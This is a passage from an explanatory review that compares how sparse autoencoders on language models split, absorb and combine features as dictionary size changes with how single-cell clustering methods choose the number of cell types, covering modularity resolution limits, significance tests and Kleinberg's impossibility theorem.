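New content is the easiest effect to compare with cell types. Sequencing more cells can reveal a rare type, just as a larger dictionary can reveal a feature for a rare chemical element. But clustering gives every cell a label, so a rare type without its own cluster is grouped with other cells, as the planarian photoreceptors were with other neurons. When the rare type gets its own cluster, the change looks like a split. An SAE can instead leave a missing feature in its reconstruction error, as the 768-latent SAE seems to do with "make sure". Stitching uses that error to tell new content from a split, but Leiden clustering has no equivalent error.

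Another change more closely resembles dividing a cluster. According to a reply in the comments under Bussmann and Leask's post, the SAE with 768 latents has a single weekday latent, while the SAE with 49,152 has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The direction of the weekday latent is close to the mean of the single-day directions, much as a k-means centre is the mean of its members. However, the larger SAE also has latents that respond to several days, so the new latents overlap, which k-means clusters cannot do.

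Combining features into a single latent has no obvious counterpart in cell clustering. In the earlier example of five cell types that may or may not be under stress, a clustering that records both needs ten clusters from the start, so it never has separate groups for type and stress to combine. A small SAE can have separate latents for colour and shape, which a larger one replaces with a latent for each coloured shape. If the larger SAE uses only one of these latents at a time, it is effectively a clustering. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that a large enough dictionary could give each data point its own latent, as k-means does when $k$ equals the number of cells.

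Doublets can also mix two cell types in one cluster. Biologists treat doublets as errors, whereas a blue square really is both blue and square.

Division and combination can be hard to tell apart. Bart and colleagues trained another meta-SAE on the directions from all eight GPT-2 SAEs and used it to examine a latent for the word "talk". In the SAE with 24,576 latents, this latent had a single part, for talking and speaking. In the next larger SAE, it split into seven latents. One fires on "talk" as a noun and adds a part for verbs used as nouns, while another fires on "talk" at the start of a sentence and adds a part for commands. Each new latent covers a narrower use of "talk" but also combines it with something else. The latent for "talk" as a command adds little information if the smaller dictionary already had a latent for commands, but some new content if it did not. The single part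 in the smaller SAE may be partly an artefact, because directions that recur across the eight SAEs appear more often in the meta-SAE's training data and so are more likely to get their own meta-latent.

The three effects also happen at the same time, so it is difficult to choose one good size. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had eleven latents for San Francisco where the smallest had one. Yet they could find latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name all of them. Like the planarian clustering, the largest SAE was too fine in some places and too coarse in others. If a privileged granularity exists, it may differ from one part of the list to another.

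### The number of latents as a setting

Researchers choose an SAE's dictionary size, so saying that it "found" 49,152 features only restates their choice. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes the dictionary size from the unknown number of features in the network.

The number of latents that fire is not a reliable count of the network's features, even though nobody sets it directly. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, about 2% of latents were dead (silent across 10 million tokens) at the smallest size, 35% at the middle size and 65% at the largest. The 34-million SAE therefore had only about 12 million working latents. This doesn't mean the network had run out of features, because some London boroughs still had no latent. The researchers expect better training to leave fewer latents dead.

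The number of working latents depends so much on the training method that it cannot be a direct measurement of the network. Braun and colleagues trained three SAEs, each starting with 46,080 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The first learned to reconstruct the activations in the usual way and ended with about 26,000 working latents. The second learned to preserve the network's output when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, and ended with about 22,000. The third also had to preserve activations in later layers, and ended with about 15,000. All three harmed the network's predictions by similar amounts, and the one with the fewest working latents did the least harm. Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, could also reduce the number of working latents with little loss in performance.

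### Limits of the evidence and later work

Leask and colleagues studied two small language models, using SAEs with at most 98,304 latents. They found that the smaller SAEs are incomplete and that many latents in a larger one share parts. They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all, but another method, or a different way of training SAEs, might still find a canonical set. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose whichever suits the task. In their tests, the size at which a single latent best predicted a label, such as the sentiment of a review, varied between datasets.

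The training method seems to affect how much latents share. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied meta-SAEs to ordinary SAEs and to Matryoshka SAEs, in which nested initial portions of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input alone. At the largest dictionary size, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the ordinary SAEs' latent directions and 42% in the Matryoshka SAEs'. The shared structure grew with dictionary size in the ordinary SAEs but stayed roughly constant in the Matryoshka SAEs, so having more latents does not inevitably lead to combination.

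Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and its meta-SAE together, penalizing latents that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild from shared parts. On GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average tendency of latents to fire together by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6%, but increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. One latent for the word "too" split into two, one for uses like "too hot" and one for uses like "me too". The gains were modest, and only 51.6% of matched latents scored better than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, the effects on latents' tendency to fire together were small and mixed.

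According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so a missing parent latent does not show that the network lacks the parent feature. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) reverse the meta-SAE reading by treating some latents in small SAEs as mixtures of the more basic latents in large ones. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in their 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. The larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad latents and added narrow ones, whereas k-means clusters only became smaller as their number grew.

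## Tests where the correct grouping is known in advance

Researchers don't know in advance the correct grouping for a tissue or a language model, so they can simulate data with groups they chose themselves. They can also use real data in which they already know some of the groups, such as a mixture of laboratory cell lines or a list of words sorted by first letter.

In these tests, the main problem with clustering algorithms has been that they often report groups that do not exist, while the main problem with SAEs has been that their latents can have the wrong boundaries even when the number of latents is exactly right.

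### Clusters in a single population

Suppose a simulated tissue contains one kind of cell, and the cells differ only by chance. The correct number of clusters is one, but many algorithms return several, which is called over-clustering. K-means always returns the number of clusters the user sets, and Leiden can usually find some densely linked groups in random variation.

Analysts normally then test which genes differ between the clusters, using the same cells that formed them, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Suppose one gene's activity follows a bell curve across 100 cells of one type, and an analyst puts the 50 lowest cells in one cluster and the 50 highest in the other. The two averages will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and an ordinary t-test will give a p-value below $10^{-20}$. This p-value is not evidence of two cell types, because the split created the difference.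 Real clustering uses many genes at once, which weakens the effect on each gene but does not remove it.

Ramseier, Navia and colleagues call this reuse of data "double-dipping" in *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* and warn that it leads to false discoveries. The mouse atlas's threshold of 150 seems vulnerable to the same problem, since it relies on summed p-values from testing clusters on the same cells that produced them. The atlas also requires a twofold difference in activity, which should screen out many trivial splits, but clustering can exaggerate that difference too.

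Repeating the clustering on slightly different samples is not a reliable safeguard either. If a single population is longer in one direction than in the others, an algorithm may cut it across the middle every time, producing a stable split that does not separate two types.

### A significance test for each split

Grabski, Street and Irizarry (2022), in *Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data*, ask whether two clusters could have come from one population. Their method, sc-SHC, arranges the cells in a tree and tests each split, starting from the top. A blog post that works through the code, *Significance Analysis for Clustering Single-Cell RNA-Sequencing Data* (2023), gives the quantity that it tests as

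$$W = \frac{E_{\text{all}} - (E_1 + E_2)}{N}$$

where $E$ is the sum of squared distances between the cells in a group and the group's mean, and $N$ is the number of cells. $W$ measures how much tighter the groups become after the split. Almost any sensible split makes it positive, so the method needs to know how large $W$ would be if there were only one population.

To find out, the software fits a one-population model to the cells at that split, preserving each gene's average activity and how genes vary together. It simulates ten datasets from this model, with up to 1,000 cells each, and forces each into two clusters. The ten values of $W$ show how much improvement clustering can produce from noise alone. Because the simulated cells are clustered too, the comparison accounts for double-dipping.

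The software's example dataset has 1,154 cells from two groups of equal size. Its first split easily passes, with a $W$ of about 3,542 compared with 848 to 1,140 in the ten simulations. The test gets stricter further down the tree. A branch with a tenth of the cells has to pass at about a tenth of the original significance level, which limits the number of false splits across the whole tree.

The version published in 2023 applied the test to the Human Lung Cell Atlas and an atlas of the mouse cerebellar cortex. It found several cases of over-clustering but also recovered cell types that experiments had validated. Some splits in published atlases could therefore have come from a single population, but these results give little evidence of how common such splits are in other atlases, including the mouse brain atlas with 5,322 clusters.

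### Pruning a tree that is too fine

A method that never splits anything would avoid over-clustering, so a fair test also needs datasets with several populations. In *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data*, Sant, Mucke and Corces (2025) used such a test to compare their own method, CHOIR, with 14 others.

CHOIR first divides the cells into clearly too many clusters. It then works upwards from the finest clusters, comparing neighbouring pairs. For each pair, it trains a classifier to tell the two clusters apart, and trains others on the same cells with the labels shuffled. If the real labels are no easier to predict than the shuffled ones, CHOIR merges the two clusters. Starting with the finest clusters helps it detect real differences deep in the tree, which top-down tests can miss if the first split above them does not pass.

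In principle, the shuffled labels are a weaker comparison than Grabski and colleagues' simulations. A clustering algorithm groups similar cells together even in pure noise, so its labels may be easier to predict than shuffled ones. The main argument for CHOIR is therefore how well it performs in practice.

Sant and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 1, 5, 10 or 20 populations and between 500 and 25,000 cells. On the 25 datasets with one population, only CHOIR, sc-SHC and SC3 consistently avoided over-clustering. Five of the other methods could not have given the right answer, because they assume at least two clusters. On the more complex datasets, sc-SHC and SC3 sometimes merged separate populations.

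The researchers also used real data from a pool of 190 cancer cell lines. Cells from different lines should never share a cluster, and CHOIR was the only one of six methods that kept all 190 apart. It also split some lines further. In a melanoma line and a breast cancer line, the two clusters were dividing and non-dividing cells, and both groups appeared in larger, independent datasets from the same lines. These groups are probably states rather than types, but they are not noise, so 190 was only a minimum for the correct number of groups.

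Methods like these can rule out some fine divisions, but Sant and colleagues say that the number of cells and the depth of sequencing will always affect how finely a method can separate cells. A significance test therefore finds the finest division that the data can support, which may be coarser than the finest division in the tissue.

### The arithmetic of absorption

The simplest test data for SAEs are activations that researchers build by adding up directions they chose. Suppose 15% of inputs contain only a parent feature, 5% contain both the parent and its child, and 80% contain neither. Each feature has strength 1.

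A faithful SAE has one latent for the parent feature and one for the child feature, and both latents fire when both features are present. With absorption, only the child latent fires on those inputs. Its direction is the sum of the two feature directions, so it can reconstruct both features by itself.

| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 80% | 0 | 0 |
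| parent only | 15% | 1 | 1 |
| parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| **average activation per input** | | **0.25** | **0.20** |

Both versions reconstruct every input perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them, and it favours absorption by 20%. Chanin and colleagues prove this more generally by letting absorption vary from $\delta = 0$ (none) to $\delta = 1$ (complete). On inputs with both features, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent supplies the missing part. With the numbers above, the average activation is

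$$0.05(2 - \delta) + 0.15$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so each small step towards absorption lowers the loss, and nothing in the formula makes training stop halfway. If every latent's direction must have length 1, as in many SAEs, the child latent has to fire at 1.41. The loss with absorption is then about 0.22 instead of 0.20, which is still lower than the loss without it.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the prediction by training a small SAE with exactly four latents on four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) could occur only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the child, while the two unrelated features were unaffected. An SAE can therefore learn the wrong features even when it has the correct number of latents.

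Absorption does not require a strict hierarchy. The SAE still showed a weaker version of it when the child feature occurred without its parent 5% of the time. Absorption can also be partial if the parent feature's strength varies. In one example, the parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the child was present, and it did not fire when the parent feature was slightly weaker than usual.

### Words sorted by first letter

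The full list of features in a real language model is unknown, so Chanin and colleagues tested for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using a feature that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave the model prompts that asked for a word's first letter, with a few solved examples, and recorded its activations at that word. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples. The probes succeeded, which showed that the activations contained the letter, so missing information could not explain a latent's failure to fire.

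They then examined public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No SAE's best latents matched the probes. To measure how much of the gap came from absorption, they followed these steps:

1. Find the latent that best identifies words with a given letter, and add further latents as long as each one clearly improves the result. This allows for ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l".
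2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
3. For each such word, estimate how much switching off each latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent matters far more than any other and its direction at least slightly resembles the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in SAEs with more latents and in SAEs with a lower L0. Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including those trained for the study on two other small models.

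A specific latent can take over the function of a general one, as happened with the word "short". The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the figure for the main "starts with S" latent. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers removed that part of its direction, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the spelling task. The model was therefore getting the first letter from this latent, even though anyone reading its top examples would label it "short".

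The measured rates probably understate the problem, because the method misses cases where several latents share the parent's direction or the parent latent fires weakly. It also works only in the first 18 layers of Gemma 2 2B, since later layers have moved the letter information to another position in the text. The exact rates depend on the cutoffs in the first and last steps, which came from inspecting examples by hand.

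The effect of dictionary size matters most for granularity. A larger SAE may keep a latent for words starting with S, but that latent covers fewer of those words as more of them get their own latents. Two SAEs can therefore both seem to contain the same broad feature even though their latents for it activate on different words. Researchers designed Matryoshka SAEs partly to reduce this problem.

### When the L0 is wrong

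Absorption gets worse at a low L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has one correct value and that other values give wrong features. Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

Their simplest simulation has five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so two are present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then set the L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE from the correct solution, but training moved it away. One feature tended to occur alongside the other four, and the latents for those four each gained a positive component of its direction. When the researchers made that feature tend to occur without the others, the component was negative. Unlike absorption, this mixing can occur without a hierarchy, as long as the features are correlated.

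In a larger simulation, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, training produced an incorrect dictionary because it had a lower reconstruction error than the correct one. With the L0 set to 5, the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88, while the trained SAE had an error of 2.73. A limit of 5 forces the correct dictionary to leave out features that are present, and latents that mix correlated features can make up for some of that loss. A researcher who compared the two dictionaries by reconstruction at equal sparsity would reject the correct one.

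Setting the L0 too high also produced mixed latents, but many others stayed correct, whereas setting it too low damaged every latent. This damage was also harder to undo, since SAEs that started with a low L0 did not fully recover when the researchers raised it to 11 during training.

The true L0 of a real network is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a property of the dictionary that would indicate it. Latents that mix the same features should point in more similar directions. In the simulation, the average similarity between latents was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and latents predicted labels best near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

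The figure of 200 is a rough guide. For some layers the similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0, and the researchers recommend their measure mainly for ruling out bad values. In the first-letter experiment, the cleanest letter latents in early layers occurred at a lower L0, between 25 and 50, but that experiment used different SAEs and a single task. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have improved while others had got worse. A single L0 for the whole dictionary may be too low for some features and too high for others.

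Still, this is some of the better evidence for a privileged setting. If a network's activations are sums of separate features, then the average number of features present on each input doesn't depend on the researcher's preferences. Bioconductor, by contrast, calls the resolution parameter in cell clustering arbitrary. But a correct L0 would not determine the dictionary size, since SAEs with very different numbers of latents can have the same L0.

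### When several children are present together

A low L0 does not always favour narrow latents. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies families of features in which several children can be present at once, such as apple, banana and pear within fruit. It uses "absorption" to mean that the children collapse into a single shared direction. This is nearly the reverse of what happened to "short", where the parent latent stopped firing, so "collapse" is a clearer word here.

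Suppose each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. If $k$ children are present, the SAE can use $k$ narrow latents, or one broad latent that fires $k$ times as strongly. The narrow latents reconstruct the input perfectly, and with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent they cost $\lambda k$. The broad latent costs only $\lambda$ in penalties but misses each child's own part, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The broad latent is therefore cheaper when

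$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

When $\alpha^2 = 0.5$ and two children are present, the broad latent is favored once $\lambda$ reaches 1. With five children present, the threshold falls to 0.625. With only one child present, the broad latent is never favored, because both options use one latent and only the narrow one is exact. The best granularity therefore depends on how often related features occur together, as well as on how much they differ.

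In 30 simulated settings, the point at which the broad latent gave a lower loss than the narrow ones was always within 5.3% of the prediction. This check compares the two losses directly, so it mostly confirms the algebra. Trained SAEs are a harder test, and they switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which all had families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a broad latent alongside some narrow ones.

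The evidence from a real network is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested Pythia-160m, a small open language model, on families of words from the WordNet dictionary. Their preregistered test failed, with a correlation of +0.41 instead of the required −0.6 or lower. They traced the failure to the size of the families and developed a new measure, which compares how closely the SAE's latents match the parent's direction and the children's. They finalized this measure before trying it on new families. On these, its correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers agreed with the theory, and randomly assembled families did not reproduce the result. This is reasonable support, but it comes from one small model and a measure chosen after the first one failed.

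### Whether cells have anything like absorption

A general cluster loses cells when one of its subtypes gets a separate cluster, much as a parent latent loses inputs to absorption. The loss is easier to repair in cell clustering. Nobody seems to have tested this comparison, so it rests on reasoning about how the two methods work.

Suppose a blood sample has one cluster labelled "T cells". Finer clustering moves the regulatory T cells, a subtype that restrains immune responses, into their own cluster, and the rest keep the old label. Combining the two clusters restores the full set of T cells exactly.

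The gap is harder to repair in an SAE, where it is an error because latents can overlap. To find every word starting with S, an analyst would have to combine the main latent with all the latents that have absorbed some of its words, and the labels of those latents give little indication of the absorption. An absorbing latent may also represent several parent features at once. For example, "short" is both an adjective and a word starting with S, so its latent could have absorbed part of both features.

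Absorption could still mislead a biologist who forgets that a label has narrowed. Counting only the cells in the cluster labeled "T cells" would miss the regulatory T cells. A marker gene that all T cells express could reveal the mistake, much as the linear probe revealed the missing words. The share of marker-positive cells outside the labeled cluster would roughly correspond to the absorption rate.

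The L0 results suggest another parallel. A clustering has an L0 of 1 because it puts each cell in one cluster, even if the cell has a type, a stage of division and a level of stress. If those properties are correlated, the cluster's average will mix them, as latents mixed correlated features when the L0 was too low. For example, if the cells in a cluster are often stressed, stress genes will seem to be part of the cluster's identity.

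### What the test data take for granted

Simulated data contain whatever structure their makers assumed. Grabski and colleagues' test assumes that cells in one population follow a particular statistical distribution. If a real population follows a different one, the test may report two types where there is one. Sant and colleagues acknowledge that simulations cannot reproduce every aspect of real cells. The SAE simulations assume that features are directions at right angles that add together. A network that represents some things differently might not have a true L0 in the same sense.

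The simulations also fix the granularity in advance. A dataset with 20 simulated populations has a correct number of groups because someone chose 20. If a method finds them, that is a good reason to trust it on tissue that consists of separate populations, but it is not evidence that real tissue does.

Real data with known labels avoid some of these assumptions, but the labels usually define only one level of granularity. Cancer cell lines gave 190 groups, some of which contained both dividing and non-dividing cells. Spelling gives 26 first letters, but an SAE may have separate latents for "L" and "l". Chanin and colleagues do not count that split as a mistake, because either one latent or two could be more useful, depending on the task.

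## What the mathematics of clustering says about a correct number of groups

Unlike the cancer cell lines and the first letters of words, most tissues come without labels, so researchers have to choose the number of groups using a score or a rule. Mathematicians have studied how such scores and rules behave on any dataset, and their results show limits on what a clustering algorithm can reveal about granularity.

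### Modularity depends on the whole network

Many single-cell analyses look for the clusters with the highest modularity. With a resolution parameter $\gamma$, the score is

$$Q = \sum_s \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \gamma \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of links in the whole network, $l_s$ is the number inside group $s$, and $d_s$ is the sum of the link counts of the group's nodes, so a link between two members counts twice. The first term is the share of the network's links that lie inside the group. The squared term is the share expected there if every node kept its number of links but the links ran between random nodes. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the squared term, which favours smaller groups.

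Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, applied the original score, with $\gamma = 1$, to a network whose groups are obvious. It has 30 cliques, which are groups in which every node links to every other. Each clique has five nodes and ten internal links. The cliques form a ring, with a single link between neighbours, so the network has 330 links and $d_s$ is 22 for each clique. Keeping the cliques apart gives

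$$30\left[\frac{10}{330} - \left(\frac{22}{660}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.876$$

and merging them in pairs gives

$$15\left[\frac{21}{330} - \left(\frac{44}{660}\right)^2\right] \approx 0.888$$

Treating each pair of groups as one gives a higher modularity score, so an algorithm that maximizes modularity perfectly will merge groups that are plainly separate. A better search algorithm would not prevent this, because the problem is how modularity scores groupings.

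Merging two neighbouring cliques raises the score if the number of links between them is greater than $\gamma$ times the number expected by chance. The expected number is $22 \times 22 / 660$, or about 0.73. The cliques share one link, so they merge when $\gamma$ is 1. If $\gamma$ is above about 1.36, $\gamma$ times the expected number is greater than one, and they stay apart.

This threshold changes with the size of the network. Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues (2007), in *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, show that a ring of $n$ cliques with $m$ nodes each separates correctly only if

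$$\gamma > \frac{n}{m(m-1)+2}$$

For cliques of five nodes, the threshold for $\gamma$ is 0.91 with 20 cliques, 1.36 with 30 and 2.73 with 60. At $\gamma = 1.5$, the cliques in a ring of 30 are separate groups, but in a ring of 60, neighbouring cliques merge. *The Projection Method* (2023) makes the general point that at any fixed $\gamma$, neighbouring cliques merge once the ring has enough of them.

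In another example from Kumpula and colleagues, a network has four groups of ten nodes, and maximizing modularity correctly separates them. After a clique of 60 nodes is attached by a single link, modularity is higher when the four groups are merged into one, although nothing inside or between them has changed.

Similarly, adding cells from another tissue to a dataset could merge the separate clusters of two rare types, even if the resolution stays the same. Sequencing more cells of every type should matter less, because the actual and expected links between two clusters would grow at about the same rate. Graphs of real cells are much messier than rings of cliques, so we can't use the examples to estimate how often such merges happen, but they are a good reason to recheck the resolution after adding cells from a new tissue.

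Maximizing modularity does not determine the right resolution parameter $\gamma$ either. Raising $\gamma$ only increases the amount the formula subtracts, so the score is always highest at $\gamma = 0$, with everything in one group. Kumpula and colleagues know of no principle for choosing the value in advance, and they find that no single value works well when groups differ greatly in size. This may partly explain why one setting was too fine for some planarian cells and too coarse for others.

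Fortunato and Barthélemy recommend looking inside each group for smaller ones. This works for the ring because a merged pair of cliques, considered alone, has a modularity of about 0.45 when split and zero when left whole, so a second round of clustering would separate it. But repeated splitting needs a rule for when to stop, such as the mouse atlas's threshold of 150.

The other score that Leiden can use, which counts links and pairs of cells, avoids the problem because it does not include the size of the network. Two neighbouring cliques are joined by one of 25 possible links, so they stay apart at any $\gamma$ above 0.04, however long the ring is. Each clique stays whole at any $\gamma$ below 1. Researchers call such a score resolution-limit-free, meaning that it gives the same groups when applied again to only some of them. This property is useful but guarantees little. *Axioms for Distanceless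 Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that a method that makes each connected piece of a network a group also has it, and that method would put the whole ring in one group.

### Three reasonable properties that conflict

Modularity is only one score, and a different method might avoid its faults. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) considered methods that take the distances between items and return a single partition, in which each item belongs to exactly one group. He proposed three properties that such a method should have.

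Take four cells. A and B are 2 units apart, C and D are 1 unit apart, and every other pair is 10 units apart. Suppose a method returns the groups {A, B} and {C, D}.

- Scale invariance means that multiplying all distances by the same number does not change the groups. The method should still return {A, B} and {C, D} if the distances become 20, 10 and 100.
- Richness means that every partition is possible for some set of distances. Other distances should be able to produce four single cells, one group of four, or {A} and {B, C, D}.
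- Consistency means that the groups stay the same if distances inside them shrink and distances between them grow. If A and B move to 1 unit apart and the two pairs move to 20 units apart, the answer should not change.

Kleinberg proved that no clustering method can have all three properties: richness, consistency and scale invariance. Richness requires that some set of distances makes the method put every item in one group, and that another set leaves every item on its own. Consistency requires that shrinking the distances in the first set leaves the result the same, because every pair is inside the group. Dividing the second set by a large enough number makes each distance smaller than its counterpart in the first. Scale invariance then requires the items to stay separate, but consistency requires them to be in one group.

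The conflict also arises between less extreme partitions, such as cell types and their subtypes. Suppose a method with scale invariance and consistency returned the types for one set of distances and the subtypes for another. A third set could have tiny distances within each subtype, moderate distances between subtypes of the same type, and huge distances between types. With suitable rescaling, this third set strengthens both earlier answers, so the method would have to return both partitions at once, which is impossible. If such a method returns one of these levels for some set of distances, it can therefore never return the other for any set.

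Single linkage, an old clustering method, illustrates the effect of giving up each property. It starts with each item in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups, measuring the distance between two groups as the distance between their nearest members. The final grouping depends on when the joining stops.

| Stopping rule | Property that fails | Example with the four cells |
|---|---|---|
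| stop at two groups | richness | no distances can produce three groups |
| stop when the nearest groups are more than 5 units apart | scale invariance | multiplying all distances by ten turns two groups into four single cells |
| stop when they are further apart than 15% of the largest distance | consistency | moving the two pairs further apart makes A and B join |

In the last row, the cutoff starts at 1.5, so C and D join but A and B do not. Moving the pairs from 10 to 20 units apart raises the cutoff to 3, so A and B join even though the distance between them has not changed. As in the network with the clique of 60, distant items affect whether nearby ones merge.

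Single-cell software clusters a graph, but the theorem still applies to the whole procedure, from distances to clusters, if the settings and random seed stay fixed. Multiplying all distances by ten does not change which cells are nearest neighbours, so the procedure is normally scale-invariant. It must therefore lack richness or consistency.

### Scoring partitions instead of choosing one

Consistency is the property critics most often reject. Suppose each half of a cluster contracts into a tight group of its own. Only distances inside the cluster have shrunk, so consistency requires the method to keep the two groups in one cluster. *Clustering Redemption* argues that it would be more natural to return one more cluster than before. One proposed repair requires consistency only while the estimated number of clusters stays the same.

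Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), give an example in the other direction: a change that consistency allows turns data with six good clusters into data better described by three. This can happen if some of the gaps between clusters grow much more than others. They argue that the impossibility comes largely from asking for a single best partition, and propose a measure that scores every partition instead. Consistency then requires only that strengthening a partition not lower its score, so another partition may still overtake it. With scale invariance and richness restated in the same way, the three properties no longer conflict.

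One measure with all three properties is the relative margin. It uses one representative item from each group and divides every other item's distance to the nearest representative by its distance to the second nearest. The score is the average of these ratios, using the representatives that make it lowest. Another such measure is the weakest link, which divides the longest step needed to move between items within a group by the shortest distance between groups. For both measures, a lower score is better.

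These two measures can give different numbers of groups, even for the four cells above. Grouping the cells as {A, B} and {C, D} gives a relative margin of 0.15. Splitting A from B lowers it to 0.10, so three groups score better than two on this measure. The same split raises the weakest link from 0.2 to 0.5, so two groups score better on that measure. The reply to Kleinberg shows that scoring partitions is coherent, but a researcher still has to choose a score, and that choice can determine the number of groups.

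Ackerman and Ben-David note that the errors minimized by k-means and similar methods usually favour either finer or coarser partitions, even after normalization. It therefore makes sense to use these errors only to compare partitions with the same number of groups.

### Returning a tree

A single partition cannot show both types and subtypes, but a tree can. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, studied methods that return a tree in which each join has a height. They set three conditions, which are similar in spirit to Kleinberg's but not the same:

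- Two items with nothing else in the dataset join at a height equal to the distance between them.
- If the items of one dataset map to items of another without any distance growing, no pair joins at a greater height in the second dataset.
- No pair joins at a height below the smallest distance in the dataset.

Single linkage without a stopping rule is the only method that meets these conditions. Two items join at the smallest height h for which a path through the data connects them with no step longer than h. For the four cells, C and D join at 1, A and B at 2, and the two pairs at 10.

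The condition about shrinking distances excludes complete linkage, which measures the distance between groups by their farthest members. Suppose points A and C are 3 units apart, B and C are 4, and A and B are 5. Complete linkage joins A and C first, at a height of 3. If the distance between A and B shrinks to 2, A and B join first, and C joins them only at 4. A and C therefore join later, although the distance between them is still 3.

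Single linkage is also stable, meaning that if no distance changes by more than some small amount, no height changes by more than that amount. But it has a serious weakness, which Carlsson and Mémoli acknowledge: it gives the same tree for a long line of evenly spaced points as for a compact group whose members are all equally close. A thin trail of intermediate cells could therefore join two dense cell types at a low height. Many practitioners prefer average or complete linkage for this reason, even though small errors in the data can change the trees those methods produce.

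The uniqueness depends on the exact conditions. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, used trees without heights and kept closer to Kleinberg's properties. Under their version of consistency, strengthening a partition that appears in the tree must not remove it. New subgroups can appear below it, so the properties no longer conflict. Infinitely many methods meet these conditions, and some contradict one another. On one set of five items, single linkage reports a group of four that a stricter method leaves out. The stricter method accepts a group only if each member is closer to every other member than to anything outside.

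These results support reporting a hierarchy, as the mouse atlas does with its four levels, because a hierarchy can add finer groups without discarding the broad ones. They do not show which level to choose. As Kuroda and colleagues point out, Kleinberg's theorem also applies to any rule for cutting a tree, because the result is a single partition. The three stopping rules in the table all cut the single-linkage tree, and each violates at least one of the theorem's conditions.

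A tree can also contain levels that mean very little. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) reports a hierarchical algorithm that recovered all the cliques in a ring of 24. In each of three runs, the first level merged several cliques and the second separated them. The second level is clearly the right one for this network, because the cliques are all alike and there is no reason to group a clique with one neighbour rather than the other.

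Kleinberg's theorem is about partitions, which put each item in exactly one group, so it does not cover SAEs, where one input can activate several latents. An SAE can in principle have latents for both a broad feature and a narrower one within it, just as a tree includes both a parent and its child. In practice, absorption often stops the broad latent from activating on some inputs that have the broad feature.

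### Data with clear gaps

These results don't show that real cells lack distinct groups. The ring has 30 obvious groups whether or not modularity finds them. Kleinberg's theorem covers a method's behavior on every possible set of distances, so a method could fail on distances that never occur in biology and still group real cells correctly.

If a dataset has clear gaps, the exact setting matters much less. Single linkage returns the same two groups of the four cells at any cutoff between 2 and 10 units. The score without a resolution limit returns the same cliques at any $\gamma$ between 0.04 and 1. Kuroda and colleagues prove a related result for trees. Every method that meets their conditions returns all groups that are far enough apart, but the required separation depends on the method and can be very large.

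If the groups stay the same over a range of settings, that is therefore some evidence for a privileged granularity. Cells with tight subtypes inside well-separated types could have two such ranges. In the sweeps described earlier, the number of planarian clusters rose with the resolution, so not every group has clear edges. But two of the blood clusters stayed separate at a lower resolution that merged much of the rest, as we would expect if gaps surround only some cell types.

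## What the mathematics of sparse dictionaries predicts as they grow

A larger SAE could in principle keep its broad latents and add narrow ones beside them, which a single partition cannot do. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether it will. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, William Dorrell shows that a common training objective breaks up strict hierarchies, and that with unlimited latents the splitting continues until each input activates at most one latent. Peng and colleagues predict that as dictionaries grow, they recover more of a fixed list of features, and that broad features that split eventually return.

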